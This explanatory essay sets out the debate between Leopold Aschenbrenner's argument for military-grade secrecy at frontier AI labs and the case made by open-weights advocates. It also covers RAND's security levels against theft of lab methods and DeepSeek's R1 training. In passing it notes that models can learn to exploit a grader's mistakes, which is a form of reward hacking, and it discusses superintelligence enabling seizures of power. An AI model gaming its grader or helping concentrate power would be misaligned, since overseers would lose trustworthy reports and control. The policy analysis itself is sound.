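# Aschenbrenner's case for AI secrecy and the reply from advocates of open weights

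## What did Aschenbrenner want kept secret, and why?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called Situational Awareness. He argued that American AI companies must guard their most advanced models, and the methods for making them, as closely as the United States guards its submarine blueprints, or China would take them and catch up. Advocates of open models, who want developers to publish their models for anyone to use and change, reply that such secrecy would fail, slow American research and concentrate power. The dispute is about the most capable models at a given time, known as the frontier. Aschenbrenner did not object to releasing models a couple of years behind it.

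Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 at the top of his class, and worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. By the time the essays appeared, he had left and was starting an AI investment firm. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released the same day, Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on several points he had covered briefly in writing.

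Aschenbrenner wanted to protect two things, the weights of AI models and algorithmic secrets. A trained model's weights are a large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify, usually without the training data. These are called open weights, though people often call such models "open source", as Aschenbrenner did. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, or for getting the same result with less computing power ("compute"). A thief who took only the weights would have one finished model, but with the algorithmic secrets and enough chips, they could train new ones. Even if both were protected, as long as a company sells access to its model, another developer could train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation.

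### Why a lead matters

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy starts from a forecast. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, which is roughly what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argued that companies could then run millions of automated researchers and compress a decade of progress in methods into a year or less. He called this the intelligence explosion and expected it to end in superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human.

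Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how a lead in superintelligence could change the balance of power. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. Aschenbrenner thought the leader might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire.

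Much of Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy depends on this step. If AI improves more slowly, or if its military uses resemble those of earlier technologies, then the theft of a training method is industrial espionage, which is damaging but bearable and hardly justifies turning laboratories into military bases. He conceded that his error bars were large and that progress might stall.

Aschenbrenner thought China could get enough hardware to compete. Chinese factories could already make chips of the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and he expected them to make far more within a few years. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. But China lacked the algorithms of the leading American labs. Its best models in early 2024 matched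 those of second-tier American labs, and some borrowed heavily from American open releases. Yi-34B, for example, had essentially the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. He therefore thought China's path was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

Aschenbrenner thought the labs' secrets would be easy to steal. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs knew the most important ones, and that there were almost no background checks. Situational Awareness quotes a US indictment alleging that a Google employee got AI code out of the company by pasting it into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a company some chance against the most capable states.

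Aschenbrenner thought the size of the American lead mattered for safety as well as for war. With a lead of one to two years, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that its systems were under control. With a lead of one to two months, it would not dare to. He dismissed the hope of an early treaty, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. But he thought a clear American lead might make a deal possible, because China would see that it could not win and would accept limits in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. So a reader who cares about AI accidents but not about American primacy still has a reason to take the case for secrecy seriously, provided that the leading country would actually use its lead to proceed carefully. Aschenbrenner gave fewer reasons to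 think it would do this than to think it could.

### Secrets first, weights later

Aschenbrenner wanted both model weights and algorithmic secrets protected, but on different timetables. He wanted protection for the algorithmic secrets "starting yesterday". Someone who stole the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model family, would have had one model that was going out of date and little idea how to build its successor. But the labs were already inventing the methods they would use to build AGI, and a leaked method could not be made secret again. He predicted that without better security, the key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, that is, by mid-2026.

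Weights become more valuable to steal close to AGI. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher on the eve of the intelligence explosion. China could run copies of it in its own data centres and immediately erase the American lead, however large. Preventing such a theft requires new hardware and redesigned data centres, both of which take years. He therefore wanted work on weight security to begin at once too, though a theft would do little damage yet.

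Aschenbrenner thought a company could keep a method secret. Perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and a company can vet and watch that many. He pointed to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, where an employee could give away the firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet the edge lasts for years. The comparison is limited because trading firms are not a foreign intelligence service's first priority, and Aschenbrenner agreed that no private company could withstand that kind of attention alone. He also addressed the objection that stolen recipes are useless without tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing the work. He answered in Situational Awareness that Chinese labs had already learned to run large training jobs, and that the additional recipe would fit into a one-hour call.

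As a first step he asked the labs for the standards of a secretive hedge fund, or of Google's handling of customer data. Against an all-out Chinese effort he listed much more in Situational Awareness:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base, for running models as well as for training them
- research staff who work in SCIFs, the secure rooms in which US officials handle classified material, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
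- rigid separation of who knows what, and sign-off by several people before any code runs
- encryption built into the hardware, close scrutiny of the hardware supply chain and strict limits on outside software
- continual test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

Only a government can threaten leakers with prison or guard a data centre with soldiers. A security expert Aschenbrenner cited thought China could probably still steal the weights even after a full private crash programme, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance of theft to below 10%. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted such a project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a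 prediction, though he also called it the only sane option.

He knew that all this would slow research, but he thought the slowdown was worthwhile for the country, even if not for any single company, because keeping 90% of the speed as a national advantage was better than having everything stolen. On his own trend for algorithmic progress, explained below, a 10% slowdown would leave algorithms about 1.6 times less efficient after four years than they would otherwise have been. That is worth accepting if secrecy protects an efficiency advantage of a factor of 10 or more, but not if the secrets get out anyway, as advocates of open weights expect.

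### What a lead is worth in compute

Aschenbrenner claimed that American labs' secrets, if the labs could keep them, would be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he thought export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold.

The unit behind these figures is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, so that half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. In Situational Awareness he put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about 0.5 OOM a year: each year, researchers learn to reach the same performance with roughly a third of the compute. Multiplying a developer's computing power by the efficiency of its methods gives its effective compute. Suppose that two countries improve at this rate and one runs *t* years behind the other. With equal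 hardware, the leader's advantage in effective compute is

10^(0.5*t*)

| Lead | Advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 3 years | 32 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

His "10x-100x" therefore assumes a lead of two to four years. In the interview with Patel he spoke of "a few years of lead", but when Patel doubted that the gap would be so long, Aschenbrenner settled on two years, which gives only 10x. The threefold cost of the chip controls corresponds to a lead of just under one year. By his reckoning, leaks that shortened the United States' lead by a year would cancel the benefit of the controls.

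The rate is uncertain. The best data come from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less precise, and the leading labs had stopped publishing the data needed to settle the question. Aschenbrenner gave a range of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude for the four years to the end of 2027. At those rates, a two-year lead is equivalent to having 3 to 32 times the compute.

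The comparison with chips has a different weakness, because its threefold figure accounts for price but not supply. Situational Awareness derived the figure by comparing Huawei's Ascend 910B, which cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100, with Nvidia's H100, which was perhaps three times better and cost $20,000 to $25,000. Aschenbrenner called it a critical open question how many Ascend chips Chinese factories could make. If they can make too few, the controls set China back by much more than a factor of three, and secrecy matters somewhat less by comparison.

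Aschenbrenner made a further claim that the formula does not cover. Developers had improved their models by training them on ever more internet text, which was running out, a problem he called the data wall. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and a standard crawl of the web contained about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Labs were therefore looking for ways for models to learn by working on problems, through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), self-play and synthetic data. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. A lab that found the equivalent for general intelligence would gain more than a reduction in the compute it needed, because competitors without the method could not get past the data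 wall however many chips they bought. This is the boldest part of the case for secrecy, and the Chinese company DeepSeek tested it seven months later with its model R1.

### What he said about open source

Aschenbrenner's fullest statement on open models is a footnote in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that open-sourcing everything would give the Chinese government free access to American superintelligence, which it could exploit with more data centres and less caution. It would also spread new weapons of mass destruction to every rogue state and terrorist group. He added that people overrate the importance of open source as AGI approaches. With clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars and the key methods no longer public, he expected two or three companies to lead and no community of volunteers to build AGI.

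The same footnote ends with an exception. He expected "a different variant of open source" to remain important, with "models that lag a couple years behind being open sourced", which would spread the benefits of the technology widely. Similarly, he told Patel that he wanted to keep AGI away from the Gulf dictatorships but was happy for them to run last-generation models. He could be relaxed about this because of the trends he described. Computing power for the largest training runs was also growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, so effective compute rose about tenfold annually, and a two-year-old model would have had roughly a hundredth of the effective compute of a new one.

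Aschenbrenner also made the testable prediction that the gap between the best closed models and the open ones would widen. He thought open models were good in 2024 because the labs had published nearly everything until a year or two before, from the basic architecture to the rules for dividing compute between model size and data. Now that publication had stopped, he wrote in Situational Awareness, "open source will have a much harder time competing". This prediction assumes that outsiders cannot quickly find the same methods for themselves, but it does not depend on espionage failing.

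### The graphite precedent

Patel challenged that assumption. He asked why Chinese engineers, if they could master large training runs on their own, couldn't master the new paradigm too. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner replied, and told a story from the Second World War that he also tells in Situational Awareness.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down while absorbing very few. Heavy water works but is scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and works if it is pure enough. At Columbia University in 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low value. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured a much higher value in Heidelberg. He had no American figure to check it against, so the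 German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner called this "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

Historians used to tell it in much the same way. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), worked from Szilard's papers and concluded that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. (He dates Fermi's result to the spring of 1940; Aschenbrenner has the autumn.)

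Later work has undermined the story. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe had overestimated the absorption of pure carbon, but he was right about the graphite he tested. It came from Siemens and was the best that Germany made in quantity, yet its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would. The equivalent figure was about 3.4 for the least pure graphite that Fermi's group considered and about 1.4 for the grade developed for the first reactor. By April 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron independently of Fermi. In its February 1942 review, the German Army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because nobody in Germany could make it purer.

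The Americans nearly gave up on graphite as well, but in the winter of 1941–42 the project's physicists found an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks needed all the coke they could get. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon works, but Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted the same value, and they would still have needed the coke.

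Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, dispute part of this. They cite letters of 1947 between Heisenberg and Siemens according to which purer graphite would have been no problem. Park and colleagues have a good answer: the hotter furnaces Siemens probably had in mind drive off metal oxides but leave the boron behind. But Popp and de Klerk's account doesn't support Aschenbrenner's version either. They found no document that records the choice of heavy water, and they place it soon after a failed experiment in the spring of 1940, before Bothe measured the Siemens graphite. That date is hard to reconcile with Bothe's testing graphite the following January. On either account, Fermi's silence probably did not decide the German choice of heavy water.

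Another episode in Weart's history supports secrecy better. In April 1939 a French team ignored Szilard's pleas and published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed, so openness did help a rival. Keeping quiet worked less well. In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, held back a paper predicting that reactors would breed a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Popp and de Klerk relate that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached nearly the same conclusion in Germany that summer. In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, Weart later found that physicists in four countries, cut off from one another by the war, had independently discovered a basic formula of reactor theory at least six times. Most of them made no use of it. The Germans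 of 1941 had the ideas but lacked the materials and the industrial effort. Aschenbrenner's case is different because he thinks China has the industry, and he relies on the ideas being scarce.

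## Why do advocates of open weights reject secrecy?

Few advocates of open weights answer Aschenbrenner by name. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made his case three months before Situational Awareness appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published his seven weeks after the paper and did not mention it. The American researchers who began campaigning for open models in 2025 argue against closed development in general. These objections are still relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument, and he anticipated most of them.

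### Leaks

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 along with an essay by Zuckerberg, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because rival states are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from able to prevent such a theft. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's adversaries to have the best ones, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. This position was easier for Meta to take than for OpenAI because, as Zuckerberg noted, Meta does not depend on selling access to models.

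Aschenbrenner agreed that the labs' security was poor but thought they could fix it, noting that some trading firms keep their methods secret and that only a few dozen people need the details of a given breakthrough. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he also wrote that the Chinese government probably did not yet take AGI seriously, so the labs only had to improve their defences faster than China intensified its espionage. Even if China can steal a model, publishing it also gives it to everyone who could not have stolen it.

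RAND, an American research organisation, has made the most detailed study of whether labs can keep their methods secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts, listed 44 techniques that a thief might use and defined five levels of protection. Each level includes the ones below it and should stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Some of what the lab must add |
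|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | up to $1 million | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
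| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | up to $10 million | Networks with no outside connection; limits on foreign travel; staff must report relationships |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | Security clearances; no remote work; living quarters on site |

Methods are harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep its weights on guarded servers and off laptops, but its methods are in code, documents, slides, messages and the memories of its staff. A thief may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen to steal one. The most valuable methods are no harder to steal than the rest. For example, someone could learn the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by overhearing a phone call.

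The experts worried most about people, especially employees who talk too freely at conferences and parties. They thought even an amateur could get secrets out of a former employee. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them a job. AI is a newer risk, because a coding assistant that can read a lab's whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another.

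Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner that labs can keep secrets much better, and they too rely on dividing up knowledge. At level 4, a spy who got a job at the lab should learn only one compartment's methods. But they point out that engineers and IT staff need to know many techniques to apply them, so Aschenbrenner's "dozens" will fit only some breakthroughs. They say only that a lab at level 5 could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. These are expert judgments, since nobody has measured how much leaks at each level. They suggest that good security would stop many thefts but that a determined state would still get something.

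### The cost in speed

Zuckerberg also warned that confining American innovation to closed labs made it more likely that the United States would not lead at all. The ATOM Project, a campaign started in August 2025 by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives fuller reasons in its manifesto, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published by Interconnects. The manifesto argues that closed labs spend nearly everything on their next model. Outside researchers work on ideas that may pay off in two, five or ten years, but they need strong open models to work with. The transformer itself came from Google, which published it.

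Aschenbrenner wrote that nearly all progress at the frontier now came from the labs and that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant". The leading labs had also stopped publishing before he asked them to tighten security, so the country was already suffering much of the harm that ATOM describes. His proposals would add a different harm by slowing work inside the labs.

According to the RAND study, labs would begin to notice this at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how they operate. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from several areas, as they often do. Recruitment would suffer too. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The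 same article cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not get a clearance.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights, replied in the article that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups working directly with frontier models, because most lab work doesn't require access to the full weights. That is a good answer for weights, but not for methods. The 2026 study, which Nevo co-wrote, concludes that protecting methods requires broader restrictions on daily work, because the methods are spread across many people and documents.

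Aschenbrenner's main reply was that working at 90% of the speed and keeping the secrets is better than losing everything. He was comparing perfect security with total loss, but the actual outcome would probably fall somewhere between them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two countries start level. Over four years American labs find methods that make training 100 times more efficient, which is Aschenbrenner's trend, and Chinese labs find methods worth a factor of 10 by themselves. Without leaks the United States ends up with a tenfold advantage, equal to the two-year lead he settled on with Patel. Now let security slow American research by a fraction *s*, and let a fraction *f* of the lead leak, measured in orders of magnitude. The remaining advantage is

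10^((1 - *f*)(1 - 2*s*))

| Slowdown | Nothing leaks | Half the lead leaks | Everything leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1 time (no advantage) |
| 10% | 6.3 times | 2.5 times | 1 time |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1 time |

Aschenbrenner compared 6.3 with 1, and on those terms he was clearly right. If lax labs would lose only half the lead, perfect security that slows progress by 10% is still worth having (6.3 against 3.2). But if the stricter rules slow progress by 30%, even perfect security leaves the United States worse off than lax security would (2.5 against 3.2). The United States is also worse off than under lax security if the rules slow progress by only 10% but half the lead leaks anyway.

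The slowdown counts double in the formula because Chinese labs are advancing at half the American speed, so a 10% loss of speed shrinks the lead by 20%. Even perfect security therefore justifies a 10% slowdown only if more than a fifth of the lead would otherwise leak. The faster Chinese labs advance on their own, the more a given slowdown shrinks the lead. If they found methods worth a factor of 32 in those four years, the same 10% slowdown would shrink the American lead by 40%.

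Aschenbrenner gave the 10% figure only as an illustration. He added that the government would eventually demand security anyway, and that a sudden crackdown would slow research much more than building up security gradually. Anyone who shares his forecast of a crackdown has a good reason to start early.

### Who would hold the power

Andreessen's argument came out of a quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI, and Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project. Confino (2024) reported the quarrel for Fortune in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*.

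Andreessen took the comparison literally. He wrote that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI needed security clearances, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Aschenbrenner quotes this passage to support his case but leaves out the follow-up, in which Andreessen called every part of the scenario absurd. AI is mathematics, not a nuclear weapon, Andreessen wrote. He argued that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it, and that the government should not nationalise AI companies, formally or in effect.

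They disagreed about whether AI is like the bomb, but agreed that if it is, the labs need military security. Andreessen said himself that his remark about nightly downloads was an assumption, so it is weak evidence that China had penetrated the labs.

Andreessen defends open source as a way to keep a few large companies and government agencies from controlling the best AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, added that nobody was asking to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open source, partly for military security reasons.

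In *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I* (2024), a blog post replying to Aschenbrenner, Juraj Bednar shares this objection but thinks Aschenbrenner may well be right about the pace of AI. Bednar wants governments and militaries kept out because the Manhattan Project ended with the bomb being used. He would prefer AI companies to work fully in the open, or else to improve their security without government help, since he says governments "do not have anything special". However, the RAND study suggests that some measures at the highest security levels may be impossible without government help.

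Aschenbrenner worried about concentrated power too, but he was more afraid of company heads than of the state. In *The Project*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, he argued that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. In his view, the American military could already seize power, but courts, elections, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. Those checks have been tested for centuries, he argued, while the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Congress had known nothing of the Manhattan Project, so he wanted lawmakers involved in this one and suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials. Allied democracies would provide a further check. Once the danger had passed, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it turned its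 work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would leave superintelligence to private companies. Publishing the weights would not spread power evenly either, since only a few organisations could afford the data centres needed to make full use of them. But Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship weakens his case for trusting the state. Situational Awareness warns that a dictator could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient robots and no longer need to fear a coup. An American president in charge of the project could do the same, leaving no generals to refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate. Until someone does, the objection to private companies also applies to his project.

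### Building on China's models

The advocates' remaining objection is that if American labs keep their best models closed, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. In 2024, by contrast, Chinese developers relied on American open models, and Situational Awareness reported that concern about this had reached China's premier.

A year later, ATOM was worried about American reliance on China. According to its manifesto, at least five Chinese labs were releasing open models that matched or beat the best American one. The ten highest-ranked open models on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, were all Chinese. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, American and Chinese models had each reached about 300 million downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models were more than 400 million downloads ahead by March 2026.

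Downloads are a better sign of interest than of use, but developers' choices of which models to adapt followed a similar pattern. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of new language models on Hugging Face by August 2025, while the share based on Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50% to 15% in under a year. Even American academics were doing much of their reinforcement learning research with Qwen.

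Interconnects raises the concern that this could lead to hidden backdoors, insecure code, censored answers, and free models that undercut American companies as subsidised exports do, but it doesn't document any cases. Jared Dunnmon, a former technical director for AI at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, also argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the United States needed to lead in open-source AI. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* complains that each Chinese release instead makes American policymakers more afraid of openness.

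ATOM asks for at least one American lab with 10,000 or more leading chips to train open models. It doesn't ask OpenAI or Anthropic to publish everything, and it calls the closed labs' work extraordinary. Aschenbrenner could accept an open lab if its models lagged by a couple of years, but ATOM wants them to be among the best in the world. His exception for older models works only while nobody else gives away better ones. An American lab following his rule in August 2025 would have released models of GPT-4's generation, when developers could already download much better ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

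Aschenbrenner might answer that downloads will hardly matter once one country has superintelligence. A 2025 essay, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, criticises him for passing over the years before then. Its author, who supports open source in general but fears what powerful open models could do, says that *Situational Awareness* treats them as "a side note". He also cites an estimate that open models were only about a year behind closed ones, although Aschenbrenner had expected the gap to widen. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that a lab might well release a year-old model during an intelligence explosion, but that much stronger systems could by then contain the damage. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident of this. If progress is slower than he and Aschenbrenner expect, the country whose open models everyone uses will have influence for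 many years.

For a long time the American side of this contest was mostly Meta. In July 2024 Zuckerberg expected Llama to be the most advanced model in the industry starting the following year. The two Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 fell short of that. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not release its weights. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

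Zuckerberg argued for open models again in August 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a computer with a single graphics card, and he called for lower US barriers to open models so that American ones could compete with China's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In October Meta released a model with 816 billion, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. In that title, Meta claims first place only among American open models.

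## What did DeepSeek's R1 show about keeping methods secret?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, and a paper on how to train such a model. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but had not published its method. R1 roughly matched o1, the successor to o1-preview, in mathematics and competitive programming. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% after R1's release. Both sides of the argument over secrecy found support in the release.

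Aschenbrenner had especially wanted labs to protect methods like this one, which could get them past the shortage of internet text.

### How R1 learned to reason

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from V3-Base, a model DeepSeek had trained to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic with answers that a program could check, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A mathematical answer earned a reward if it matched the known solution, and code earned one if it passed a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. For each problem, training then made the answers with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

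The score that decides this is called the advantage. If answer *i* earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i - mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, -1, -1 and +1. If just one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on training. But if all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

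An older technique trains a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and computing power. Guo and colleagues also did not use an AI model to grade the reasoning problems, because the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. This limits the method to tasks whose answers a program can check. For writing, they still needed human examples and AI graders.

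DeepSeek tested the models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Reinforcement learning alone raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model, R1-Zero, had seen no worked examples at this stage, but it began to write longer answers and to check its own work. Its answers also mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning and another 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from its own partly trained model.

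R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with the 79.2% that OpenAI had reported for o1. The two were also close in competitive programming. R1 did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and much worse on questions about obscure facts (30% to 47%).

A later version of the paper puts the cost of this training at $294,000. That covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and the main runs used only 512 chips. It leaves out V3-Base, for which DeepSeek had reported a cost of $5.58 million. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called even that figure misleading because it omitted research, experiments and data. DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, according to press reports. The training was therefore cheap only for a company that had already paid for the base model,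 the research and the chips.

### Four ways to catch up

A rival can catch up with a leading lab by stealing its weights, stealing its methods, distilling its models or discovering the methods independently. The security Aschenbrenner proposed defends against both kinds of theft. It helps only partly against distillation, because a lab can hide its model's reasoning and block suspicious accounts but must still send answers to its customers. It cannot prevent independent discovery.

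There is no public sign that DeepSeek used stolen weights. Anyone can download R1 and inspect its design, and OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs, not that it had stolen a model. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, attributed DeepSeek's V3 to "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering.

Theft of a method is harder to rule out, because it may leave no trace in the finished model. But DeepSeek had little need to steal this one. Its researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared, and the rest of R1-Zero's training method is simple.

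On 29 January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" used its models' output for distillation, as Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported. It said it had seen evidence of Chinese groups trying to copy American models in this way, which Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) noted would breach OpenAI's terms of service. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further and said that OpenAI had evidence against DeepSeek itself, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. OpenAI was still reviewing that evidence and did not publish it at the time.

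DeepSeek answered in the later version of its paper, where Guo and colleagues wrote that they had trained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3-Base might have learned from them indirectly. For R1's later training, they described examples that came mainly from DeepSeek's own models, some of which human annotators rewrote or checked.

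Distillation may explain some of V3's ability, but it doesn't explain R1's reasoning well. Users of o1 could see its final answers but not its full chain of thought, so there was little reasoning to copy. R1-Zero also improved on the AIME through trial and error. But it needed a base model that could sometimes find the right answer, and Guo and colleagues partly credit the reasoning in V3-Base's web training data. Some of that reasoning could have come from OpenAI's models.

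Independent discovery fits the evidence best, though DeepSeek had a hint. OpenAI's release of o1-preview showed everyone that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked. The French neutron measurements of 1939 had similarly alerted rival governments. OpenAI could have kept this secret only by not selling the product, or at least not saying how it was made.

### What R1 proved

Yann LeCun argued that R1 showed open models were overtaking proprietary ones. He wrote on social media that DeepSeek had built on open research and Meta's open tools, and that everyone could now build on DeepSeek's work.

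R1 is good evidence for the first half of the advocates' case, that secrets do not last. OpenAI's unpublished method gave it a lead of about four months, and if DeepSeek developed a comparable method independently, military security at OpenAI would not have made the lead longer. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, but DeepSeek matched this one sooner, apparently without a leak.

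But a simple method is easier to rediscover than a complicated one. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published that January, that every leading company regularly finds ways to get more from its chips. He says these improvements are often about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. A lab that keeps ten of the small improvements to itself is about six times as efficient as one without them, and a rival must find all ten to catch up. R1 provides little evidence about how long that kind of advantage lasts.

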